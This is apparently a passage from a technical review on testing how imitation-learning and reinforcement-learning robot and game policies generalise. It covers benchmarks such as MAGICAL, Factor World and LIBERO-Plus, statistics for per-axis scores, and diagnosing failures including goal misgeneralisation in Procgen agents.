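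For MoveToCorner, which has no Layout variant, the prediction depends on whether All includes Jitter. The suite's documentation, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020), describes All as the variant where "all applicable randomisations are applied". This suggests that All includes Jitter, but the documentation doesn't list the changes task by task, so the table gives predictions with and without it. For MoveToRegion, the prediction is the same either way because Layout already moves everything.

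| Task, algorithm and view | Product | Product with Jitter | Lowest single score | Measured on All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToRegion, GAIL, robot-centred | 0.28 | – | 0.40 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| MoveToRegion, GAIL, fixed | 0.08 | – | 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| MoveToRegion, cloning, robot-centred | 0.32 | – | 0.48 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| MoveToRegion, cloning, fixed | 0.08 | – | 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| MoveToCorner, GAIL, robot-centred | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 ± 0.16 |
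| MoveToCorner, GAIL, fixed | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 ± 0.12 |
| MoveToCorner, cloning, robot-centred | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
| MoveToCorner, cloning, fixed | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

The product rule predicts the MoveToRegion scores well. However, the two fixed-view rows for that task are weak evidence, because changing Layout alone brings the score so close to zero that every rule gives about the same prediction.

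The clearest sign of an interaction comes from GAIL with the fixed view on MoveToCorner. The policy scores 0.59, while the predicted score is 0.88 from Colour, Shape and Dynamics alone and 0.72 with Jitter included. A shortfall of 0.29 from the first prediction would be far too large for chance. The shortfall from the second is 0.13, roughly two standard errors with five training runs, so an interaction is likely but not certain. Testing Jitter and Colour together would be a good next step, since these two changes lower the policy's score most.

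The scoring may also contribute. MoveToCorner gives partial credit that decreases with the block's final distance from the corner, and the argument about overlapping failures applies to successes and failures, not to distances. Two changes that each leave the block slightly short of the corner could together leave it far short.

The other six tasks add little evidence. Changing the layout alone reduces GAIL's score to 0.32 or less on each of them, and their All variants also change the number of blocks, which no test isolates.

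### Factor World

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests pairs of changes on a much larger scale. It introduces Factor World, a simulated suite of 19 robot-arm tasks with 11 adjustable factors, and also reports tests on a real robot. All the policies learned from demonstrations.

Factor World's 11 factors are the lighting, the camera, the table's position, the textures of the table and the background, distractor objects, the robot arm's starting pose, and the object's texture, size, shape and starting position. The study covers seven of them in three tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door). It leaves out object size and shape because a scripted demonstrator that can handle any object is hard to write, and the arm's starting pose because a user can usually control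 it. The object's position changes in every episode, including those in training, so the results contain no score for this change, which did the most damage in MAGICAL.

Xie and colleagues trained policies by behavioural cloning on 5, 20, 50 or 100 training environments, each with its own value for every factor. For each test they kept the training environments but drew 100 new values for one factor. New distractors and lighting produced the smallest generalisation gaps, followed by new backgrounds. New table textures, table positions, object textures and camera positions produced larger gaps. Going from 5 to 100 training environments reduced the largest gap from about 0.4 to less than 0.1.

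For the real robot, they trained a policy on more than 115,000 human demonstrations and tested it on picking up six objects. They ran 12 trials for each new value, which makes 24 or 36 trials per factor:

| Change | New values | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractors | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 2 | 45.8% |

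Xie and colleagues conclude that the order of difficulty is consistent between simulation and reality. This holds for the split between harder and easier factors, with table texture and camera among the harder ones in both settings, but not for the order of the three easier factors. Changing the background was the easiest change for the real robot but the hardest of those three in simulation. They suggest this is because the real demonstrations contained many different backgrounds. The order of difficulty thus depends partly on the training data.

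The camera results support this reading. All the real demonstrations used one head angle, so the real camera test measures extrapolation from a single value. In simulation, the camera varied during training and the test values came from the same range, so the simulated camera test measures interpolation.

The simulated results also suggest that the ranking by Kirk and colleagues is more useful for comparing tests of the same factor than for comparing different factors. Xie and colleagues kept the test textures and distractors out of training, while the test camera positions lay inside the training range. Under the ranking, the camera changes should therefore have been easier than the new distractors, but they were among the hardest changes. A plausible reason is that moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, whereas a policy can ignore a new object beside the target.

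Range had a large effect too. Xie and colleagues varied the positions of the camera and the 70-by-40-centimetre table by up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 centimetres in each direction. The gap roughly doubled as the range widened, even though training and testing used the same range. Tripling the range in three dimensions gives the camera 27 times as much space, so a fixed number of training environments covers it much more thinly.

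### What Factor World shows about pairs

On the real robot, Xie and colleagues combined a new table texture with either a new background or new distractors. The success rate was 52.8% with the new texture alone, 55.6% with the new texture and background, and 50.0% with the new texture and distractors. They take this as a sign that the second change does not reduce success further.

The results for these two pairs can't show whether that view or the product rule is right. The product rule predicts 51% and 46%, too close to the other view's predictions to tell apart when the standard error with 36 trials is about 8 points. The predictions are close because new backgrounds and distractors each lower the score only slightly on their own. Combining a new table texture with a new camera angle would have been a better test, since the product rule predicts 26% for that pair and the lowest single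 score is 46%.

The simulated experiment covers all 21 pairs of the seven factors. It compares the success rate for each pair with that for the more harmful of its two changes:

$$D_{AB} = \frac{s_{AB} - \min(s_A, s_B)}{\min(s_A, s_B)}$$

For 16 of the 21 pairs, *D* lies between −6% and 6%. Two of the other five, distractors with a new object texture and distractors with new lighting, were easier than the harder of their two factors alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study the factors one at a time.

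Many of the pairs near zero would also satisfy the product rule. Under that rule, *D* equals minus the share of successes lost to the milder change, so if that change eliminates 4% of successes, *D* is −4%. Only pairs of two harmful changes are informative. Table texture, table position, object texture and camera position form six such pairs. Five pairs fall outside the band, and two of those involve distractors, so at least three of the six must lie inside it. If each change in those three or more pairs eliminated well over 6% of successes on its own, the product rule predicts too large a loss for them, and the same scenes must be failing under both changes.

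This differs from MoveToRegion, where the product rule fitted well. The difference may be because most of Factor World's changes disrupt the policy's ability to interpret the camera image, so the policy fails in a scene that is hard to interpret, whichever change is made. In MoveToRegion, moving a region and recolouring it may test separate abilities. Neither study tested this explanation.

The evidence that factors can be studied one at a time comes from pairs of visible changes, tested on policies trained by behavioural cloning. It doesn't extend to three or more changes at once, or to hidden factors such as friction. The results for pairs are also averages over three tasks, which can hide interactions that run in opposite directions on different tasks.

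### Two and three changes on real robots

Wang and colleagues tested larger combinations in the study that opened this section. Their method takes 50 human demonstrations of a task and generates 250 more by placing the robot and the objects in front of artificial backgrounds. It also trains the policy's vision network to tell the relevant objects apart. The table shows average success over five tasks on each of two robots, the single-armed UR-5e and the two-armed AgileX, with and without the method.

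| Robot and training | 10 distractors | 10 backgrounds | 10 distractors, 5 backgrounds | 3 distractors, 3 backgrounds, 4 kinds of lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e, plain | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| UR-5e, RoboAug | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| AgileX, plain | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| AgileX, RoboAug | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With RoboAug, the AgileX robot does better when three factors change (0.60) than when two do (0.46). The three-factor test adds new lighting but has only 3 distractors on the table instead of 10, and the reduced clutter may well outweigh the effect of the lighting. The number of changed factors is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the level of each factor stays the same across tests.

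The UR-5e averages appear to agree with Factor World, since 0.52 for both changes is only slightly below the 0.57 for distractors alone. The separate tasks give a very different picture:

| UR-5e task, with RoboAug | 10 distractors | Backgrounds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in a pot | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Move a lemon | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Stack bowls | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Store a carrot in a drawer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
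| Open a drawer and put corn in | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

In the pot task, the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts with either change alone. Even if the two changes spoiled entirely different attempts, it would succeed in 80% with both, but it succeeds in only 36%. In the last task, the robot does much better with both changes than with either one alone. The average does not show these opposite effects of combining the changes because they largely cancel out.

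The apparent interactions between background changes and distractors may not be real. The combined test used 5 backgrounds and the background-only test used 10, and on the pot task the policy's success fell from 90% to 54% just because the set of backgrounds was different. The distractor scores also rest on only 20 attempts per task, which gives a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. A sound test would use the same backgrounds and distractors throughout and run four conditions for each task: no change, changed backgrounds alone, distractors alone, and both together.

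## Scoring each axis and stating the uncertainty

A per-axis score needs a comparison with the base condition and a margin of error. A success rate of 60% on a test variant can mean that the change greatly reduced performance or had no effect, depending on the policy's success rate without the change. That 60% is also a much less certain estimate if it comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts than if it comes from 600 in 1,000.

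### Gap and retained fraction

With $s_0$ for a policy's base score and $s_i$ for its score on axis *i*, the per-axis gap $G_i$ and the retained fraction $F_i$ are

$$G_i = s_0 - s_i, \qquad F_i = \frac{s_i}{s_0}$$

The two measures can rank policies differently. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, list success rates for two vision-language-action models on the standard LIBERO tasks and on the image-noise variants in LIBERO-Plus:

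| Policy | Base | Image noise | Gap | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.2% | 61.3 points | 20% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 21.2% | 74.0 points | 22% |

OpenVLA looks more robust when measured by the gap, and UniVLA when measured by the retained fraction. Chance could explain the difference between their retained fractions, but not the difference between their gaps. The two measures also give opposite rankings in MAGICAL's pooled Layout results, where GAIL falls from 0.72 to 0.22 and behavioural cloning without image augmentation falls from 0.55 to 0.12. Cloning has the smaller gap but retains a smaller fraction of its score.

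When the two measures disagree, the policy with the smaller gap has a lower score in both the base condition and the variant, so the gap alone is no reason to prefer it. Since $G_i = s_0(1 - F_i)$, a policy that loses a larger share of its score can have the smaller gap only if its base score is lower. It then keeps a smaller share of a lower base score, so its score on the variant is also lower.

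A weakness of the retained fraction is that it needs a meaningful zero. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. When the opponent stood still, the PPO policy's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, so it "retained" −79%. Measured from the lowest possible score, it fell from 37 to 8.4 and retained 23%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution for Atari games, which is to rescale every score so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. MAGICAL's scores already have a similar scale.

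### Floors and ceilings

Neither measure is any use if the policy fails the base task. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, tested four policies on real-robot tasks that depend on touch and force. Each policy learned a task from 100 demonstrations. Two of them, Diffusion Policy and π0.5, use only a camera. Reactive Diffusion Policy and FTP-1 build on these two and add touch sensors. The table gives successes out of 30 attempts on four of the tasks:

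| Task | Diffusion Policy | Reactive Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | FTP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 30 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 8 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Plug in a charger | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Diffusion Policy succeeds on the charger task only about 7% of the time, so a test with a tighter socket could not have shown a drop of more than 7 points, even if the new socket had made the task impossible. A policy with a true success rate of 2 in 30 also has about a one in eight chance of failing 30 trials in a row without any change to the task. Xiang and colleagues therefore ran their variations on the doorknob task, the only one that all four policies nearly always complete. A fall in the success rate on that task has to come from the variation. However, the results describe one easy task and may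 not carry over to the harder ones.

A policy that never completes a task can sometimes still score above zero if the score gives partial credit. Diffusion Policy never tightened the screw, but it reached 58% of that task's checkpoints on average, against 36% for Reactive Diffusion Policy. A variant could measurably lower those figures even when the success rate is already zero.

Ceilings hide differences too. The training door opens after a 60-degree turn of the knob. Xiang and colleagues built two more doors that look identical but need about 72 and 80 degrees, and ran 30 episodes per policy on each:

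| Turn needed | Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and FTP-1 | Reactive Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees (training) | 97–100% | 97% |
| 72 degrees | About half | 80% |
| 80 degrees | Almost none | 53% |

The base scores did not show this split. Measurements of the robot's wrist show that the first three policies turned the knob by about the same amount on every door. They succeeded on the 72-degree door in episodes where they happened to turn it further than usual. Reactive Diffusion Policy turned the knob further when the door required it. A score of 50% on the 72-degree door therefore reflects how much a policy tends to overshoot and does not mean that it adapts half the time.

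### Comparing drops on different axes

Xiang and colleagues also replaced the 60-millimetre doorknob with one 5 millimetres narrower, and every policy failed all 10 attempts. These failures don't show that the policies cope worse with a new size than with a new turning angle, because 5 millimetres and 12 degrees share no unit. Converting both to percentages (8% narrower, 20% further) doesn't help, because the robot's tolerance for a change in size is unrelated to its tolerance for a change in angle.

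The gripper measurements show how arbitrary the comparison is. All four policies closed the gripper to about 59 millimetres on both knobs, so they missed the smaller one. They would probably have held a 59.5-millimetre knob as firmly as the original and missed a 57-millimetre one. A tester could therefore have produced a size score near 100% or near zero by choosing a slightly different knob.

A severity curve, which plots the score against the amount of change, removes some of this arbitrariness. From the door results, a reader can estimate that the success rate halves after about 12 degrees of extra turn for three of the policies and a little over 20 for Reactive Diffusion Policy. This compares policies fairly on one axis, but it doesn't rank the axes. A factor whose values have no order, such as colour, has no curve, so the tester can publish a score for each value instead.

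Reference players offer a different kind of common scale. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO trained on the original game lost 1,856 points in the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze and 89 points in one-armed Boxing. These point losses can't be compared, but each score can be divided by that of a policy trained on the variant, which gives 20% in the maze and 2% in Boxing. The percentages compare the results with what the training method could have achieved, though they don't make the two changes equally severe.

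Whatever scale a tester uses, the claim should include the tested range. Another laboratory can check the finding "fails when the knob is 5 millimetres narrower than in training", but not "weak on object size".

### How many episodes a score needs

If a policy has a true success rate *p*, the rate observed in *n* independent episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 episodes and *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points (1.96 standard errors). *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives about ±30 points for 10 episodes at the same success rate. The interval narrows as *p* approaches 0 or 1, to about ±6 points for 100 episodes at *p* = 0.9.

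Comparing two policies takes more episodes, because both scores are uncertain. The number each policy needs on each axis to detect a true difference δ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, at 80%. For success rates near 50%, this gives:

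| True difference | Episodes per policy and axis |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 30 points | 45 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the number of trials needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one at about 356 per policy, slightly fewer than the same gap would need closer to 50%.

Running 390 episodes on each of seven axes takes 2,730 episodes per policy. At ContactBench's limit of one minute per attempt, that could take 45 hours of robot time, not counting scene resets. Studies on real robots therefore usually run fewer episodes and can detect only large effects. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compares imitation-trained policies on a low-cost arm, uses 40 episodes per condition and states that it cannot resolve differences below about 25 points. Many papers don't give the number of trials behind a success rate, which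 readers need to work out what differences a study can detect. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) found that only 70 of the 113 papers surveyed on robot hands, some using reinforcement learning and some demonstrations, report this number.

The standard-error formula breaks down when every attempt fails. With 0 successes in 10 attempts, as with the narrower doorknob, it gives an interval of zero width. The exact method asks instead how high the true rate *u* could be before 10 straight failures became too unlikely:

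$$(1-u)^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31$$

A policy that succeeds 31% of the time could have produced this result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a common approximation that also works near 0 and 100%, and its table gives an upper limit of 28% for 10 trials.

Ten failures are still enough to show a large drop. A policy with 30 successes in 30 attempts has a true base rate of at least 88% by the same exact method, so the drop is more than 50 percentage points even in the most favourable case. Ten failures don't establish that the policy never succeeds. The gripper measurements are better evidence for that than the count, since a gripper that stops at 59 millimetres cannot hold a 55-millimetre knob.

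### Spreading episodes over scenes

A tester with 100 episodes to spend can run 100 scenes once or 10 scenes ten times. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) separates the two sources of noise involved. With *K* sampled scenes and *J* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{scene}} + \frac{B}{J}\right)$$

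where $\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}$ measures how much scenes differ in difficulty and *B* measures how much repeated attempts at one scene vary. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time in half the scenes and 10% of the time in the rest. Then $\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}$ = 0.16 and *B* = 0.09. Running 100 scenes once gives a standard error of 5 points, while running 10 scenes ten times gives 13 points. Repeats cannot average out an unlucky choice of scenes.

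Testing both policies on the same scenes removes the scene term from the comparison, provided the same scenes are hard for both. In this example, this cuts the episodes needed to detect a 10-point difference from about 390 per policy to about 140. Xiang and colleagues used the same 30 starting positions for all four policies. The same reduction applies when measuring a single policy's gap if its base and variant episodes use the same saved scenes.

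Pairing helps only if the analysis uses it. Suppose a policy completes 70 of 100 scenes in the base condition and 60 of the same 100 after a colour change. Treated as separate samples, the two rates differ by 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose the change turned 12 successes into failures and only 2 failures into successes. If colour had no effect, the 14 changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* uses for conditions that share object placements.

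### Variation between training runs

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of one trained policy's performance, but it doesn't show whether the same algorithm would produce a similar policy with another random seed. A claim about a particular policy needs many episodes, while a claim about an algorithm also needs several training runs.

In MAGICAL's camera comparison on MoveToRegion, pooling episodes across training runs would overstate the precision by a factor of about two. The paper averages each of the four Layout and Colour results over five training runs of 100 episodes each. The largest standard deviation between runs is 0.09, and chance variation between episodes would produce at most 0.05, so most of the spread between runs comes from training. The standard error of the five-run average is 0.09/√5 = 0.04. Pooling all 500 episodes as if they came from one policy would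 give 0.02.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* checks whether results vary more between seeds or repeat runs than chance predicts. It divides the observed variance between blocks of episodes by the variance that independent coin flips would produce, so a ratio near 1 means there is no excess variation. For the MAGICAL result, the ratio is at least 3. Feng and colleagues report 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus for their own policy, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points over five seeds. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for 10,030 episodes, so the variance ratio is about 0.9, although five seeds give only a rough estimate.

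In the best-known study of the uncertainty caused by using few training runs, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games for which most papers had reported 3 or 5 runs. They then drew small samples of these runs to see how much the papers' results might have varied by chance. The median score across games varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most research teams can run. Their analysis suggested that one algorithm might be better than another with a higher published score.

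Agarwal and colleagues recommend stratified bootstrap intervals for results with few runs. For each task separately, a program draws as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the overall score from these draws and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals too narrow with only three runs. For a per-axis profile, the program should draw whole training runs and keep each run's base and variant scores together, because a run that scores badly on one is likely to score badly on the other.

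*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) evaluates vision-language-action models on 400 configurations at each severity level, 10 for each of 40 tasks. It bootstraps by resampling whole tasks, because the 10 configurations of one task are not independent. It also repeats the entire evaluation for the three policies that choose actions partly at random, using another random seed but the same starting states and changes. This measures the effect of the policies' own randomness separately from the effects of scene choice and training.

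### Testing many axes at once

If two policies are equally good on all seven axes of a profile, and the tester tests each axis for a difference at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For seven axes, the 1.96 in the formulas becomes 2.69, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 620 episodes per policy and axis instead of 390.

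Picking out the worst axis also tends to understate the policy's success rate on that axis. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 80% on all seven axes, and the tester runs 100 episodes on each. The lowest of the seven observed scores will average about 75%, so that axis will look like a weakness. Rerunning it with fresh scenes gives an unbiased estimate. Naming the axes of interest before the experiment also helps, because fewer comparisons then need correction.

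Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether and prefer reporting effect sizes with intervals. Their reasons apply to profiles. A difference that misses the 5% threshold isn't evidence that two policies are equal, and with enough episodes even a trivial difference becomes significant. Intervals don't remove the multiple-comparison problem, though. A reader who scans seven 95% intervals for one that excludes zero has the same 30% risk of a false positive, so the intervals need widening too.

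Testers can save episodes by stopping early when a result is clear. Xiang and colleagues did this informally when they ended the narrow-doorknob test after 10 attempts instead of 30, because every policy had failed immediately and in the same way. But checking after each episode and stopping once a difference looks significant raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential procedure for comparing robot policies that accounts for the repeated checks. The procedure also works with scores other than success and failure, such as partial progress.

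### Summarising a profile

The LIBERO-Plus results in *RoboSeed* (October 2026) are good for comparing summaries because the counts are public. The policy is ABot-M0, a vision-language-action model trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. On standard LIBERO, it succeeds in 96.75% of 2,000 episodes. The gaps, retained fractions and Wilson intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

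| Factor | Successes / cases | Success rate (95% interval) | Gap | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,084 / 1,142 | 94.92% (93.5–96.1) | 1.8 | 98% |
| Background | 1,012 / 1,076 | 94.05% (92.5–95.3) | 2.7 | 97% |
| Image noise | 1,444 / 1,601 | 90.19% (88.6–91.6) | 6.6 | 93% |
| Instruction wording | 1,289 / 1,537 | 83.86% (81.9–85.6) | 12.9 | 87% |
| Object layout | 1,206 / 1,525 | 79.08% (77.0–81.0) | 17.7 | 82% |
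| Camera viewpoint | 1,050 / 1,599 | 65.67% (63.3–68.0) | 31.1 | 68% |
| Robot starting pose | 942 / 1,550 | 60.77% (58.3–63.2) | 36.0 | 63% |

These intervals treat the cases as independent, but the variants build on only 40 tasks, so each factor averages between 27 and 40 cases per task. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the starting pose would widen from about ±2.4 to ±5.3 points. *RoboSeed* lists task differences, shared seeds and variation between training runs among the sources of uncertainty its own Wilson intervals leave out. It also notes that one episode per variant can't show whether the policy would get the same result again.

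The mean over episodes, which weights each axis by its number of test cases, is 80.03%. The mean over axes, which weights all seven equally, is 81.2%. The second is higher because the two easiest axes have the fewest test cases.

The score on the worst axis, 60.77%, is the natural summary for a buyer who needs a minimum level of performance under every kind of change. However, it ignores the other axes and doesn't rank models reliably when their worst scores are near zero. In Feng and colleagues' table, camera viewpoint is the worst factor for both UniVLA (1.8%) and another model, NORA (2.2%). Ranking by the worst axis puts NORA first on a difference of about six successes in 1,599, although UniVLA's total is 3.9 points higher. The worst axis also depends heavily on severity, because a suite designer can make almost any factor the worst by making its changes more severe.

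Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. They designed it for scores pooled over many tasks and training runs. Applied to the seven factors, it gives about 84%, higher than either mean, because it discards the starting-pose score and most of the camera score. A factorised test is meant to find those failures, so the interquartile mean is misleading across axes, though it is useful across the runs within one axis.

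Their performance profile keeps more of the information by giving the share of scores above each threshold. For example, ABot-M0 scores above 60% on all seven factors, above 80% on four and above 90% on three. The profile makes it easy to compare policies at whatever level an application requires, but it doesn't show which factor each score belongs to.

Only the full per-axis profile shows what to work on, and even its ranking is partly uncertain. The intervals for lighting and background overlap heavily, so their order could be due to chance. The starting pose scores 4.9 points below the camera viewpoint, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. That would be convincing if the comparison had been planned in advance, but it falls just short of significance after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 possible pairs.

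Running more episodes could settle the order of the scores but still not show which ability is weakest. *RoboSeed* takes the low camera and starting-pose scores as a reason to improve the policy's geometric reasoning and its use of information about the robot's own state. It adds that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing them doesn't establish a cause. For example, the suite may change the arm's usual starting pose more than it changes the lighting, relative to what the policy can tolerate.

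## Finding the cause of a failure on one axis

A per-axis profile tells a tester where a policy fails but not why. A low score on new positions can come from a robot that doesn't recognise the blocks, one that repeats a memorised movement, or one that drives competently to where the target used to be. Each cause needs a different repair. Finding the right one takes three steps:

1. Watch failed episodes and note where the robot went and what it touched, as well as the score.
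2. List the explanations that would produce the same drop.
3. Build a test in which those explanations predict different behaviour, and run it.

### A memorised movement

MAGICAL's FixColour task, in which the robot must remove a mismatched block, is a simple case. Scores fell to near zero when the objects were in new positions, and Toyer and colleagues saw the robot drive a similar forward arc wherever it started.

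At least three explanations would produce the near-zero score. The policy may have memorised a movement, it may head for the place where the mismatched block stood in the demonstrations, or it may recognise that block only in the familiar arrangement. The table shows what each one predicts in three small tests:

| Explanation | Only the robot's start moves | A different block is mismatched | No blocks at all |
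|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised movement | Same arc from the new start | Same arc | Same arc |
| Remembered place | New route to the old place | Drives to the old place | Drives to the old place |
| Recognises the block only in the familiar arrangement | Probably reaches the block | No consistent route | No consistent route |

The observed arc already suggests that the robot memorised a movement, since a robot heading for a remembered place would change its route. The other two tests would still be useful. The policy has no clock and sees only the last four frames, so something in the images must keep it on the arc. Removing the blocks would show whether the policy is reacting to them.

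Toyer and colleagues designed the Jitter variant partly to catch memorised action sequences. On Jitter, behavioural cloning kept 88% of its demonstration score when the training images included randomly altered copies, and 67% without them. Most of the benefit came from shifting and rotating the images. But the altered copies hardly helped on Layout, where the policy scored 0.14 with them and 0.12 without, so they made it tolerate small deviations without teaching it to find the blocks.

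### Loss of skill or the wrong aim

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Suppose a tester moves the coin from the end of the level to the middle. One agent dies in the lava, another gets stuck against a step, and a third avoids every hazard but passes the coin and runs to the end. All three score 0, although the third has kept its skill at getting through levels and the other two have not.

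*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the third case goal misgeneralisation and the other two failures of capability generalisation. Its example of lost capability is changing the contrast of the image, which corrupts what the agent sees. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that it can happen even when the designer's specification is correct, as in CoinRun, where the agent is always rewarded for reaching the coin.

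Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its test return is low but its path τ looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the product of a fixed set of reactions. This means comparing two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over possible goals *R* and asks how likely an agent pursuing each goal would be to take this path. The second averages over simple rules *d*, which choose a move from whatever is directly in front of the agent. The weights η state how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Langosco and colleagues tried this on four kinds of path through a grid (a lower number means a more probable path):

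| Path | −log *p*(agent) | −log *p*(rule) | Classified as goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | Yes |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | Yes |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | No |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Yes |

The second path counts as goal misgeneralisation because it has a low return and a "yes". However, a program generated these paths to fit the four descriptions, so the experiment tests the definition rather than a trained policy. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

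Counting outcomes is more practical. For CoinRun, a tester can record whether the agent collected the coin, reached the end without it, or died or got stuck. The tester can also score the same episodes twice, once for the intended goal and once for the goal the agent is suspected of pursuing. A policy that scores low on reaching the coin but high on reaching the end has kept its skill.

The same check of the policy's behaviour would help explain why the fixed-view policy in MAGICAL's MoveToRegion task failed when the region moved. If the policy stopped where the region used to be, that would suggest it was pursuing the wrong goal, whereas spinning on the spot would suggest it had lost the ability to do the task.

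### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reward on modified Procgen games, using PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. In each experiment, two things went together in training and came apart in the test:

| Game and axis | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, position | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
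| Maze, position | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, colour and shape | Goal always a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests, count | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected surplus keys before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent could have learned to run right or to seek the wall that the coin had always been next to. Both aims lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept going right.

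PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A diagnosis based on the critic would therefore have favoured the other explanation, that the agent was seeking the wall.

The agent didn't ignore the coin completely. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. The agent missed the coin less often when it was visible, even if it had always been at the end of the level during training. "Runs right" therefore summarises the agent's behaviour well but doesn't fully describe it.

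More varied training reduced the failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun results, and randomising more levels helped further. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The difference may arise because a randomly placed coin can be anywhere, whereas cheese near the corner still rewards an agent for heading there.

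### Changing the ratio of keys to chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, and its return was much lower than in training.

The training objective discounts future rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only 2%. Even in levels with spare keys, training would have discouraged the habit only weakly.

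An agent that went for the nearest object would also pick up more keys when there are more of them. To distinguish this from an attraction to keys, a tester could give the agent one key and place another key and a chest at equal distances from it. An agent attracted to keys would take the key, while one going for the nearest object would show no consistent preference. The existing observations favour attraction to keys. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is carrying.

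### Colour against shape

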